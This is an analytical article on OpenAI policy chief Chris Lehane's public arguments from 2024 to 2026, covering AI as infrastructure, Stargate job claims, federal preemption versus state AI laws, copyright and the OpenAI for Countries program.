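# Chris Lehane on AI policy: his interviews and talks

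## Lehane's role at OpenAI and his case for treating AI as infrastructure

Chris Lehane is the chief global affairs officer of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and runs its policy work worldwide. Since 2024 he has argued in interviews and speeches that AI is infrastructure, like power grids and highways, that a country must build to stay prosperous and secure. His positions on regulation, his offers to foreign governments and much of his campaigning at home start from that premise.

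Before moving into technology, Lehane worked in the Clinton White House and was press secretary for Al Gore's 2000 presidential campaign. He later ran policy and communications at Airbnb, where he was working when he met Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and then became chief strategy officer at Haun Ventures, a cryptocurrency-focused venture capital firm. Lehane told Albergotti (2024), in *Sam Altman’s political ‘guru’ on the US election*, that after ChatGPT launched in November 2022 he advised Altman that he would be like a long-shot candidate who wins the nomination, famous overnight but not well known. Lehane began consulting for OpenAI in about 2023. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Chris Lehane says AI is "critical infrastructure"*, he was at Altman's side when the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, and he helped engineer Altman's return.

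That April 2024 Axios piece was his first interview as OpenAI's vice president of public works. He became head of global policy in August 2024 and was chief global affairs officer by January 2025. He still held that post in November 2026, when Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s policy chief sets five AI tests for 2028* on his memo about data centers and the next presidential election.

Lehane made his case most fully in a speech on 13 November 2024 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The transcript is in CSIS's *Ensuring U.S. Leadership in AI* (2024). He repeated and extended the case in two interviews in early 2025, one with a partner at the communications firm Brunswick, published in Brunswick Review as *A Race for the World*, and one with NPR on 30 January, for which GBH has the transcript. He spoke to BetaKit, The Logic and The Canadian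 Press on a visit to Toronto in October 2025, and to Axios again in May 2026.

### From chips to values

Lehane's argument has three steps. A country combines certain inputs to get compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI models. The country with the most compute leads in AI. That leader then decides whose values the technology carries as the rest of the world builds on it. He sums this up as "infrastructure is destiny", which was already the title of a September 2024 OpenAI report on what very large data centers would do for state economies.

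Lehane's list of inputs changes from one occasion to the next. At CSIS he named chips, data and energy, and presented them as today's version of the resources in the book *Guns, Germs, and Steel*. On NPR he added talent. By the Toronto visit, according to a Canadian Press story on CJME, he listed five: talent, capital, energy, data and chips, with no nation dominant in all of them.

Chips and energy produce computing power, whereas data is what a model uses that power to learn from, and talent and capital are further still from the hardware. So "compute" in Lehane's usage shifts from something measurable in gigawatts towards something like a country's overall capacity for AI, which makes it harder to test the claim that compute decides who leads. The longer list also suited its audience. In BetaKit's *“Stay tuned”: OpenAI teases Canadian office* (2025), Lehane said that Canada had talent,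 energy and capital, while every country was struggling with data and chips. On the CSIS list, Canada would have had only energy in its favour.

Lehane calls the distance between the United States and China the "compute gap". In the Brunswick Review interview, he put the American lead at between six months and three years and said China was accelerating faster, helped by easy access to data and by its nuclear construction. A range that wide gives a government little idea of how fast it needs to build.

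For the last step Lehane uses two labels, democratic AI and autocratic AI. He described democratic AI to Brunswick as AI that respects individual choice, privacy and the rule of law and is open to everyone. At CSIS he ended by equating democratic AI with the American version and autocratic AI with that of the People's Republic of China. The first definition concerns how a system behaves and the second where it comes from. A system can meet the second but not the first, since an American company can build one that violates privacy. Lehane has not explained how a data center's location or its owner's nationality puts democratic values into a model. Critics contest the labels partly for this reason.

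### The speech at CSIS

Lehane used the speech to launch a plan. He opened by saying that the country would need close to 50 gigawatts of power for AI by 2030, and that investors worldwide had about $175 billion ready to put into infrastructure projects. He said a single five-gigawatt cluster of data centers would create about 17,000 construction jobs and 40,000 more supporting the site, and would bring in roughly $20 billion of revenue a year. He also cited projections that AI would add a percentage point to annual GDP growth by 2027.

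The plan had five pillars, and OpenAI (2024) published a written version the same day as its *Infrastructure Blueprint for the US*.

1. AI opportunity zones, in which federal, state and local authorities would speed up permits for data centers. Communities would receive part of the compute for public use, for example at state universities.
2. A "transmission superhighway" for electricity, modeled on the interstate highways, to sort out what he called the three P's: planning, permitting and payment. In the blueprint OpenAI added fiber-optic lines and gas pipelines.
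3. Government backstops. In the speech this meant that government would commit to buying some of the compute, so that private investors would put up the rest. In the blueprint OpenAI wrote instead of commitments to purchase energy and "other means that lessen credit risk". Both versions included worker training.
4. A North American AI compact with like-minded allies, to secure supply chains and counter the bloc that China is organizing.
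5. A revival of nuclear power that would draw on the US Navy, which by OpenAI's count runs about 100 small reactors on submarines.

Lehane attributed the job figures to a report that OpenAI had given to government officials. This was probably *Infrastructure is Destiny*, which Data Center Dynamics' *Here's the 5GW, 30 million sq ft data center pitch doc* identifies as the document OpenAI showed the White House. But in that report OpenAI estimated 14,000 construction workers per five-gigawatt site, while Lehane said 17,000. OpenAI put annual revenue at $40 billion. Lehane's figure of $20 billion is close to OpenAI's estimate of the site's yearly contribution to state GDP, which was $16 billion to $20 billion. Of the roughly 40,000 jobs that a running site would support, only 4,000 would be at the data center. The rest would be at suppliers and at businesses where the workers spend their wages.

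The 50 gigawatts looks like a rounding of the 47 gigawatts of extra capacity that Goldman Sachs estimated would be needed to serve all US data center growth through 2030, a figure OpenAI cited in the report. OpenAI got the $175 billion by adding up uncommitted money in infrastructure funds for energy, telecommunications and utilities, and none of it was set aside for AI.

### What the analogies are for

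Lehane, a history major, says he defaults to historical analogies, and each of his favorites supports a different part of his case. In 2024 he offered Axios the New Deal as an example of how physical construction can benefit "everyday folks" and also prepare a country for conflict, since the same public works helped make the United States the "arsenal of democracy". He uses electricity to justify the scale of his claims and the promise of wide access, since people plug in and build things nobody planned. He uses the interstate highways to justify a federal role, because no company or single state could have laid out a national network. He also regularly cites the 1996 Telecommunications Act, mostly to support his argument about regulation.

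Lehane tends to pass over how much government funding, ownership and price control these precedents involved. The federal government paid for most of the interstate system. The Tennessee Valley Authority, which he also cited at CSIS, is a federal corporation, and state commissions set what most Americans pay for power. Taken at face value, this history supports a good deal more public ownership and price control than he has asked for.

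### A quarter of a gigawatt for Kansas

The public would benefit most directly from the proposal Lehane sketched for Brunswick Review. A company would build a one-gigawatt data center in Kansas, which has gas, wind and sun for power and plenty of farming data. It would allocate 250 megawatts to the state's universities, which would use them to build an AI model for agriculture that could serve the whole country. Visas attached to the project would bring in skilled workers from abroad, and young Kansans would no longer have to leave for the coasts.

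By OpenAI's own ratios of $100 billion of investment and $40 billion of annual revenue per five gigawatts, a quarter of a gigawatt represents $5 billion of investment and $2 billion a year in sales. That is a very large gift to a university system, and Lehane did not say who would pay for it. In the blueprint, OpenAI suggested only that states that subsidize a project could require a share of the compute, and it named no percentage. The share matters because, by the same ratios, a one-gigawatt site would permanently employ about 800 people, so without the compute Kansas would be left with some tax revenue and a modest employer.

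### Hundreds of thousands of jobs

Stargate is the $500 billion private plan for AI data centers that OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced in January 2025. OpenAI promised "hundreds of thousands of American jobs" in *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025). Nine days later, Lehane said on NPR that construction alone would create hundreds of thousands of jobs.

His own CSIS figures fall short of that. Stargate's original target was 10 gigawatts by 2029, according to OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026). That equals two of his five-gigawatt clusters, which by his figures would mean 34,000 construction jobs and another 80,000 jobs in and around the finished sites. For comparison, OpenAI agreed in August 2026 to lease about eight gigawatts of a campus in Pike County, Ohio, and forecast 35,000 construction jobs over six years and 2,500 long-term jobs,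 according to *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus* (Forster, 2026).

| Estimate | Capacity | Construction jobs | Scaled to 10 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lehane at CSIS | 5 GW | 17,000 | 34,000 |
| OpenAI, 2024 report, building workers only | 5 GW | 14,000 | 28,000 |
| OpenAI, 2024 report, with suppliers and workers' spending | 5 GW | 33,000–44,000 | 66,000–89,000 |
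| Ohio campus, from Forster | about 8 GW | 35,000 | about 44,000 |

The NPR claim is easier to support if jobs are scaled by spending instead of capacity. Stargate's $500 billion is five times the $100 billion that OpenAI assumed per site, and five times the broadest construction estimate is 166,000 to 222,000 jobs. But OpenAI left computers and network equipment out of its jobs model, so a budget that is larger because chips are expensive doesn't imply more construction jobs. AI Magazine (2025) reported another OpenAI estimate of more than 100,000 jobs from a 4.5-gigawatt expansion. At the same rate, 10 gigawatts would create more than 200,000, though that includes operating jobs. "Hundreds of thousands" is therefore defensible as a generous estimate of all the jobs Stargate might affect, but much too high for construction alone. Estimates of permanent jobs have meanwhile fallen, from the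 800 per gigawatt that OpenAI assumed in 2024 to about 300 in the Ohio forecast.

### DeepSeek and the price of a lead

The week Lehane spoke to NPR, the Chinese startup DeepSeek had overtaken ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store, with a model that seemed to need fewer and cheaper chips. Host Mary Louise Kelly asked whether Stargate had to be so expensive. Lehane called DeepSeek's model impressive but said OpenAI had released an equivalent four or five months earlier and had a better one coming that Friday. He added that more facts about DeepSeek's model might emerge. He said Stargate's $500 billion was private money, not taxpayers', and that investors were spending it because demand for AI, and so for compute, would keep rising.

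His best reply is the point about demand. If each answer costs less to produce, people may ask for many more of them, and in April 2026 OpenAI said it had already passed its 10-gigawatt goal because demand was growing so fast. That is a good reason for a business to build more capacity, but it is weaker support for the claim that compute decides who leads. If a company with weaker hardware can get within months of the leading models, extra compute may determine how many people a country's AI can serve more than whether that country stays ahead.

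Lehane also told Kelly that OpenAI was reviewing whether DeepSeek had used distillation, which means training a model on another's outputs. That possibility further weakens his argument, because a rival could then cheaply copy a lead that took a great deal of computing power to build. Lehane took DeepSeek as proof that the race was real and that building infrastructure was urgent, and he has kept that position. In the 2026 memo, he warned that the United States could lose its lead for lack of computing power.

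In an updated blueprint, OpenAI (2025) responded to the broader worry about overspending by saying that the country had invested heavily in railroads, electricity and broadband, even when some people thought it was too much, and had benefited from all three. That is true, but many railroad and fiber-optic builders went bankrupt after their booms while the country kept the track and cable, so a build-out can ruin its investors even if it benefits the country.

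### Is it a zero-sum game?

Lehane told Brunswick Review that the only question was whether $175 billion would go to US-backed projects or China-backed ones. OpenAI made the same argument in its *Comments to the NTIA on data center growth, resilience, and security*, a submission to a US government agency, writing that "there is no third option."

The sum covers general funds for energy, telecommunications and utilities, so a fund that passes on a data center in Texas can buy a wind farm in Spain. The total is also not fixed. Within weeks of the interview, Stargate's backers had announced almost three times as much for a single project. By October 2025, Lehane was saying that "everyone ends up being a winner" when governments cooperate on AI (Hemmadi, 2025, *OpenAI wants to be part of Canada’s sovereign AI play*). This is consistent with his earlier statement if the contest is zero-sum between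 an American bloc and a Chinese one, but countries within each bloc gain from working together. However, that is a claim about influence, and the figure for idle capital doesn't support it.

### An invitation to public control

Axios saw a political problem in Lehane's first interview. OpenAI's executives carefully said "critical infrastructure" rather than "public infrastructure", but either phrase was likely to encourage demands for regulation or government control. People do not usually leave essential services such as water to one company's discretion. Lehane argued at the time that if OpenAI succeeds, democratic societies succeed "by definition", which Axios compared to the old idea that what was good for the country was good for General Motors. This is an awkward defense, because if a company's success really is the public's success, the public has more reason to want a say in running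 the company.

His NPR answer, that Stargate is private money, is better, but it is hard to reconcile with the third pillar of his own plan, in which government takes on some of the risk. In Ohio, the chipmaker Nvidia has taken on that role. It is backstopping the first 4.25 gigawatts of the campus and has reportedly agreed to cover a shortfall of up to $105 billion if the developer, SoftBank subsidiary SB Energy, has to sell the site, according to Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*.

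The demands Axios predicted did arrive. Schneier on Security's *OpenAI Has Shown It Cannot Be Trusted. Canada Needs Nationalized, Public AI* (2026) argued for public ownership in response to OpenAI's offer to Canada. In November 2026, Democrats won both houses of Congress after campaigning for curbs on data center construction, and voters approved dozens of local measures against AI projects. Two days later, OpenAI asked lawmakers to make data center developers pay for their own electricity and to limit their use of non-disclosure agreements, according to Deutscher's *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations* (2026). Those rules would regulate data centers but not AI models, a far milder form of control than nationalization.

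Lehane's own position had shifted somewhat by then. In May 2026 he told Axios that AI companies and government depend on each other so heavily that they might need a new public-private hybrid to manage the relationship. He now called AI "a utility for intelligence", and utilities are among the most closely regulated businesses in the United States.

### Who gets a share

An Air Force employee at the CSIS speech asked what AI would do to institutions built around human skill, such as a service dominated by its pilots. Lehane responded by talking about how wealth is distributed. He said the gains would come so fast that society needed "almost a pre-distribution model", meaning that people should get their stake at the outset instead of waiting for taxes and transfers. He gave no example, but the Kansas proposal is one, because the universities would receive compute, a means of producing things,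 before anyone had earned a profit to tax.

Lehane sounded less sure in Toronto eleven months later, when an interviewer on stage asked whether tools like ChatGPT were democratizing access to information or simply competing with the outlets that produce it. According to BetaKit's *AI takes centre stage on Elevate's opening night* (2025), he said he worried about the question every night, then turned it into one about money, saying that AI would generate enormous sums and asking whether everyday people would be able to participate.

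By May 2026 he was telling Axios that AI companies could share the wealth they create much as Alaska shares oil and gas revenue with its residents, and that bad politics could crush them if they found no way to share it. This differs from pre-distribution, because a dividend pays out after the money has come in and doesn't change who holds the means of producing it. Alaska also has a claim on its oil because the state owns much of the land it comes from, and Lehane has not said what would give the public a similar claim on OpenAI's revenue. His reasoning had also shifted, from what the technology required to what the industry needed to survive.

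The deal in Ohio shows what a host community can get. OpenAI and SB Energy have each pledged $40 million for local projects. In a draft term sheet of November 2026, Pike County officials proposed a 15-year exemption from real property tax in return for payments of $1.5 billion if all 17 buildings go up (Pike County, 2026). Schools would receive part of the payments. This is a lot of money for a rural county, but the annual payments are fixed per building, so they would not rise if AI proved as lucrative as Lehane expects. Forster's account of OpenAI's commitments there includes no compute for universities.

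### How much of Stargate exists

OpenAI said in April 2026 that it had passed 10 gigawatts, but that figure counts secured capacity, most of which had not yet been built. In the same month, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* found 0.3 gigawatts running, all of it in Abilene, Texas, and six more US sites under construction. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* (2026) reported that two Abilene buildings due in March were still not online in June, while Amazon had completed a gigawatt for OpenAI's rival Anthropic. By 1 November, Abilene had 824 megawatts of power for computing equipment, about 8% of the original goal, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. The first 800 megawatts in Ohio should follow in 2028.

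At CSIS, Lehane had expected wind and solar to supply some of the power, alongside gas. SB Energy plans more than nine gigawatts of new gas generation for Ohio. Regulators approved a 2.6-gigawatt gas plant at the second Texas site in November 2026, according to *Texas Clears the Way* (Thomas, 2026).

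## Who should regulate AI, and how strictly

Since at least early 2025, Lehane has argued that the federal government should set the safety rules for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. He has changed his position on how strict those rules should be and on what the states should do in the meantime. In March 2025 he proposed a voluntary federal program that would shield companies from state law. By September 2026 he was calling for mandatory federal rules and endorsing state laws until Congress acted.

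OpenAI had initially favored stricter regulation. In May 2023 Altman asked Congress for an AI licensing agency and independent audits, according to Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era*. Lehane praised that testimony when he spoke to Albergotti in October 2024, but he offered a lighter model, the Telecommunications Act of 1996. He said Washington had first considered regulating the web like a TV or radio station, but the Clinton administration and Republicans in Congress then agreed to aim for American leadership of the new industry instead.

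Most of the Act dealt with telephone, cable and broadcasting companies. Its best-known provision for the internet, Section 230, protected websites from liability for what their users posted and overrode conflicting state laws. Lehane didn't mention Section 230 to Albergotti, but less than five months later he proposed combining liability protection with an override of state laws for AI.

### Testing in exchange for protection

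In the early 2025 interview with Brunswick Review, Lehane divided the work between two levels of government. The federal government would handle the safety of frontier systems, because it affects national security and the whole economy. States would protect children, curb deepfakes and help people know when content is AI-generated.

Lehane (2025) proposed a bargain between AI companies and the federal government in a 13 March filing to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which was collecting ideas for a national AI plan. A company would volunteer its models for federal testing, perhaps through a "reimagined" US AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department's testing body. In return, the company would receive liability protection, including federal preemption of state rules on frontier model security, meaning that federal law would displace those rules.

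The government would get an early look at what new models can do, with secure federal facilities for testing them. Besides the legal protection, companies would get classified intelligence about threats, an easier path to government contracts and confidentiality for whatever they shared. In a Bloomberg interview carried by Insurance Journal, Lehane said part of the incentive ought to be "that you don't have to go through the state stuff". He said the state version would be nowhere near as good as the federal one, though there was no federal AI safety law to compare it with.

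Protection from state rules would have been the only binding part of the proposal. Lehane described participation as "purely voluntary and optional", and he proposed no penalty for a model that tested badly and no power to stop its release. A company could therefore have avoided a mandatory state rule by joining a program with no mandatory rules of its own, leaving the state with nothing to enforce in its place.

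It is also unclear how many state laws Lehane wanted to displace. He complained about the 781 AI bills introduced in the states that year, but they covered subjects from deepfakes to biased algorithms, much of which he had just told Brunswick Review the states should handle. His one example of a rule to preempt was SB 1047, a California bill on frontier safety. Governor Gavin Newsom had already vetoed it in 2024, partly at the urging of OpenAI's lobbyists, according to Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*. If Lehane meant only bills like that one, the 781 figure greatly overstates the problem his proposal would have solved.

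The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and kept it testing models. The government therefore still has its part of the bargain in some form, but the companies never got immunity from state law.

A footnote in the filing helps explain why. In it, Lehane acknowledged that preemption "will require an act of Congress", so the White House he was writing to could not grant it. In December 2025, as President Trump prepared an executive order against state AI laws, National Law Review's *OpenAI's Footnote Problem* (2025) argued that states could quote the footnote in court as an admission by a company that stood to benefit from the order. That would embarrass OpenAI but would hardly decide a case, since judges decide for themselves what powers the president has, and a company's lobbying document doesn't bind the government. The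 order Trump signed that week also relied on the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court rather than simply declaring them void.

### Social media or electricity

Lehane told Axios in March 2025 that state laws assume "AI is like social media", whereas OpenAI thinks it is more like electricity. Legislators examine what a finished social media product does to its users, but electricity goes into thousands of products, so a rule on the supply in one state can burden all of them. It therefore makes more sense to regulate each use of electricity.

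This is a reasonable account of a model that OpenAI sells to other businesses. But ChatGPT is also a finished product, and according to a filing by Lehane, most of its users worldwide were under 35. For a teenager confiding in a chatbot, social media is the closer comparison. OpenAI has partly accepted that comparison. By May 2026 it had endorsed the Kids Online Safety Act, a federal bill on social media platforms, and it later supported a California law on companion chatbots.

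### Copyright as national security

Fair use, a US copyright doctrine, allows some uses of protected work without permission. OpenAI relies on it to train models on other people's writing, and faces lawsuits from copyright holders who say it doesn't apply. In the March 2025 filing, Lehane asked the government to preserve AI models' ability to learn from copyrighted material, and he told Axios that copyright was "a national security issue".

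He reasons that Chinese developers will train on everything, whatever the law says, and that American models will fall behind if their developers have to leave some of it out. Whoever wins the race "ends up building the AI rails for the world", he said on stage that month in Axios' *OpenAI's Chris Lehane*. When the interviewer pressed him on whether OpenAI trained on copyrighted material, he again brought up the race with China and asked whether people wanted a world built on authoritarian AI, with no copyright and no fair use.

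At most this shows that American companies need the data, not that they need it for free. OpenAI already pays some publishers, including the Associated Press and Axel Springer, and Congress could let companies train on everything while requiring them to pay for it. Lehane would have to show that paying would make American companies lose the race, and he offered no estimate of how much they would have to pay.

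On NPR in January 2025, Mary Louise Kelly asked him how DeepSeek's possible use of OpenAI's data differed from OpenAI training on other people's work without permission. According to the GBH transcript, Lehane compared one case to borrowing a library book, reading it and returning it, and the other to keeping the book and publishing it under your own name. By this analogy, copying a work is wrong but learning from it is not, which is close to the argument AI companies make in court.

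But Lehane was distinguishing developers who distill OpenAI's models through its official channels from a rival that distills them to replicate them. The developers have OpenAI's permission, whereas the writers Kelly was asking about had given none, so the analogy doesn't answer her question. The analogy could also help DeepSeek. If training on a novelist's sentences counts as reading, so does training on ChatGPT's answers, and OpenAI would have to base its complaint on its terms of service.

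At the SXSW conference in Sydney in October 2025, someone asked Lehane whether Australia might lose data center investment unless it relaxed its copyright law to include fair use, as the Tech Council of Australia wanted. "No," he replied, "we are going to be in Australia, one way or the other," according to Capital Brief's *OpenAI executive says it will invest in Australia*.

Lehane told Australians that they could protect their authors and still get the investment. This doesn't contradict his claim about American law, because a company can train a model in Texas and run it in Sydney, so Australian rules on training need not stop it from building in Australia. But it does weaken the broader claim in his filing that China benefits when democracies restrict training data, for which he cited the European Union's opt-out for copyright holders as an example. If such restrictions were a serious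 security problem, an ally's copyright law should have mattered to him in Sydney too. His answer also took away local industry's best argument for changing the law.

### From Congress to the states

The industry wanted Congress to preempt state AI laws, but Congress did not do so in 2025. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and later attempts to revive it also failed. The two states that mattered most to OpenAI enacted their own AI laws. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires frontier developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the similar RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect in 2027.

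Lehane now lists SB 53 and the RAISE Act among the laws OpenAI has supported. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Politico that OpenAI worked to weaken SB 53 and, before it, SB 1047. OpenAI had subpoenaed Calvin over his work on SB 53. He also said the company got the RAISE Act weakened by pressing Hochul to bring it into line with California's law. Lehane told Politico that he had particular success through the two governors, because their offices are where "the proverbial buck stops". Newsom's spokesperson denied that any one stakeholder had engineered the governor's decisions. Even so, Lehane's own account suggests that OpenAI did not support the bills as their sponsors wrote them.

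In *AI raises the stakes for national security*, an op-ed published by Fox News on 13 February 2026, Lehane (2026) compared regulating AI to chess rather than checkers, because policymakers have to think several moves ahead. Under his preferred arrangement, which he called "harmonization", the federal government would set one standard for the most powerful systems, and the states would handle consumer protection, civil rights and the use of AI in schools and workplaces. He argued that states acting alone often have to rely on liability, which punishes companies after harm has occurred, and that only the federal government has the expertise and classified systems to prevent it. He compared this to car safety, where federal standards require seatbelts and airbags.

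The point about classified systems is strong, since no state can easily test whether a model would help someone build a weapon. But the two state laws he praised in the same article require companies to disclose and report, which is a form of prevention and doesn't depend on liability. The car analogy also supports something stricter than he had proposed so far, because seatbelts are compulsory and his March 2025 testing program was voluntary.

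### Reverse federalism

In May 2026 Lehane described the new approach to Politico as "reverse federalism". Large states would pass AI safety laws that mirror one another and so "de facto create a national standard". The idea works because a company that releases one model across the country would rather follow one set of rules, and a few states with large markets can set those rules. Congress could later adopt them nationally. Lehane said he had modeled the plan on data privacy, where the technology industry secured nearly identical laws in many states while Congress failed to pass a federal law.

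That precedent explains much of the suspicion. Privacy advocates widely saw those state laws as gifts to the industry, particularly because they stopped people from suing over violations. Politico described the AI laws Lehane favored as ones "the industry can live with", with little regulatory force and little new liability for catastrophic harm. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Wants to Rewrite Its Washington Playbook With ‘Reverse Federalism’ Strategy* concluded that AI companies were now dictating their own rules. Lehane replied that regulation was coming in these states anyway, that the only question was what kind, and that government involvement gives the public confidence in the technology.

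OpenAI's endorsement of an Illinois bill is the best evidence against the critics' reading. The bill added mandatory outside audits to what California and New York required. Calvin had expected the company to fight for a version without audits. He told Politico that he was pleasantly surprised and that the endorsement looked like "a deliberate reset".

Better evidence supports the charge that reverse federalism is another form of preemption. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, a post of 15 July, Lehane (2026) said state laws should share three elements: a published safety framework with risk assessments, incident reporting and independent audits. He warned that going beyond these risked "policy creep", and said states should not manage national security risks or carry out highly technical reviews. The shared baseline therefore looks more like a limit on state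 laws than a minimum standard.

He also praised a draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, as "a productive step forward". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the bill did too little about "the dangers of advanced AI". If Congress copied the states' rules and barred the states from adding to them, Lehane would have most of what he wanted in 2025, but the companies would be subject to audits and reporting duties that his original proposal lacked.

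### Four California bills

On 9 September 2026, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane called for "mandatory, capability-based" national regulation that would apply only to the handful of companies at the frontier. It would include common testing, independent assessment, cybersecurity requirements and incident reporting. He wrote that states should "raise the bar" until Congress acted, and that harmonizing their laws did not mean freezing them. This was a clear change from his July warning about policy creep.

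He also endorsed four California bills, all of which Newsom signed that month. Two are about auditing (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026), one is about chatbots (Xinhua, *California tightens child safety rules for social media, AI chatbots*, 2026), and one is about gene synthesis (Governor of California, *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger*, 2026).

| Bill | Main effect | Signed |
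|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | Sets criteria for designating independent organizations that verify AI systems | 9 September |
| AB 1405 | Creates a registry of AI auditors by 2029 and then bars unregistered ones from audits needed to comply with state law | 9 September |
| SB 1119 | Requires child-safety audits, crisis protocols and parental controls for companion chatbots, with default time limits for children | 10 September |
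| AB 1864 | Makes gene-synthesis companies follow safety guidelines and verify their customers | 30 September |

Lehane said OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of these bills, but he didn't say which. The legislature had already passed all four when he announced his support, and Newsom signed two of them the same day. OpenAI therefore gave up little by endorsing them, and the endorsements probably changed little. They did put OpenAI at odds with the Business Software Alliance, a trade association that opposed the auditing bills, arguing that they would add to regulatory fragmentation. Lehane had made much the same complaint about state laws in 2025.

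SB 1119 affects OpenAI most directly. Its sponsors named it after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025 after interacting with ChatGPT. The bill allows a child who suffers actual harm, or the child's parents, to sue, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). The privacy laws Lehane took as his model left out this kind of liability.

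Newsom soon went beyond the bills, ordering state agencies on 18 September to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*).

Federal law moved more slowly. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Companies would still get preemption, but in exchange for mandatory obligations. Lehane had said OpenAI expected to support legislation that "materially raises the safety bar" and had urged Congress to act before it adjourned, but he did not commit to a particular bill.

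Congress had enacted neither this draft nor the Obernolte–Trahan one by early October. WilmerHale noted that leading AI executives met Trump in Washington at the end of September and endorsed an approach that favors self-regulation. Three weeks earlier, Lehane had written that AI-accelerated development "demands more than voluntary commitments".

### From missed opportunity to slowing down

Lehane's view of the danger has changed even more than his proposals. In March 2025 he told Axios that maybe the biggest risk was "missing out on the opportunity", and that companies like OpenAI had become "pretty comfortable" with how they were deploying AI responsibly. In May 2026, in Axios' *Reimagining government + business + AI*, he worried that AI was becoming unpopular, and Axios summarized him as saying that the companies needed "light regs".

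Four months later, Lehane quoted a call by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for "extreme caution" about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build increasingly capable successors on their own. Lehane wrote that this was not happening yet and that nobody should pursue it until it was safe. He also wrote that if OpenAI could not meet certain safety standards without slowing its progress, safety should come first, and that the company would slow or stop work on systems it could not adequately safeguard.

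His stated reason was "the recent jump in capabilities". He pointed to OpenAI's Astra model and to research showing that AI agents could do some tasks that take skilled researchers several days. The jump is a good reason to want outside audits and controls on synthetic DNA. It explains his support for SB 1119 less well, because Adam Raine died in 2025, before the jump.

Political pressure probably mattered too. Four days before the statement, Curi (2026) reported in *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* that the company was enlarging its policy staff as efforts to regulate AI intensified in both parties. Lehane had already told Politico that stronger rules could help win back the public.

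Lehane's promise to slow down leaves the decision largely to OpenAI, which judges under its own preparedness framework when a risk is unacceptable. He wanted governments to agree on shared thresholds but didn't propose any. He was more specific about disclosure, saying the law should require companies to notify an organization promptly if their models break through its security and access or damage protected systems.

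He also still opposed a halt that others might impose for other reasons. According to Stanciuc, he wrote in his November 2026 memo that supporting a moratorium on data centers could become the 2028 equivalent of the 2002 vote for war in Iraq.

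## OpenAI for Countries and the choice between American and Chinese AI

OpenAI for Countries is the program through which OpenAI offers governments data centers, ChatGPT and help for local startups. Lehane explained the theory behind it in October 2024, seven months before the launch. He told Albergotti that AI had reached a moment like Bretton Woods, the 1944 conference where the Allied countries designed the postwar financial system around the US dollar. According to Lehane, they expected the dollar to spread "small d" democratic values, and American AI could now do the same. He admitted the analogy was "a little bit strained at the technological level".

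He then described the world as a set of concentric circles with the United States at the center. The rest of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand) comes next, followed by NATO members and American partners in Asia. The outermost circle contains the "swing states" of Africa, the Middle East and elsewhere, which he said would have to choose between the United States and China.

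The analogy is also strained politically. Forty-four governments negotiated at Bretton Woods, and they created a monetary fund in which every member has votes. OpenAI deals with one government at a time and gives none of them a vote. Undemocratic countries, such as the Gulf monarchies, have always been able to use dollars. And in 1971 President Nixon stopped converting dollars into gold without consulting the other members. A government might fear a similar surprise from a foreign AI supplier.

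Lehane put the choice more starkly on 11 February 2025, at a briefing alongside the AI summit in Paris. He said that only the United States and "the CCP-led China" could build AI at scale, and that one of them would build the world's AI rails. Hersey (2025) reported in *OpenAI pivots to provider of 'democratic AI'* that OpenAI now wanted to offer its services to governments, and that a spokesperson expected it to start with close partners such as NATO members. The first partner was instead the United Arab Emirates (UAE), from the outermost circle.

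Critics doubt that there are only two options. Hendrix (2025), in *OpenAI Is Wrapping Itself in the American Flag*, noted that Europeans were trying to develop their own technology and that India hoped to offer a third way. He thought the biggest threat to American dominance was that frontier models might become a commodity. Lehane's claim is plausible for frontier models, but a ministry that wants a chatbot to answer questions about tax forms can use a much less capable model.

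### What a country pays and what it gets

OpenAI (2025) announced the program on 7 May 2025 in *Introducing OpenAI for Countries* and aimed for ten projects in the first phase. A partner country helps pay for data centers on its own soil and invests in Stargate. In return, it gets local computing capacity, a ChatGPT adapted to its language and public services, and a startup fund financed with local and OpenAI money. Lehane said there would be no standard deal, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI*.

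OpenAI gets customers and outside capital for expensive data centers, and the United States also benefits. At the launch, OpenAI asked partners to invest in "the global Stargate Project", but ten days later, in a paper on security, it described this as investment in Stargate "here in the U.S." OpenAI also listed keeping the world's most advanced AI infrastructure in America among its guiding principles, so partners that invest are helping to fund an American lead over their own countries.

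The US government can veto a deal because it controls exports of advanced chips, and OpenAI said it would work with the government on where to deploy its technology. OpenAI must also approve any access to its models or systems, and it assesses the risks of each new model before deploying it, since some may be too dangerous for certain locations. A country could therefore help pay for a data center and still be unable to run the newest model in it.

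By October 2025, Hemmadi could point to three forms of partnership:

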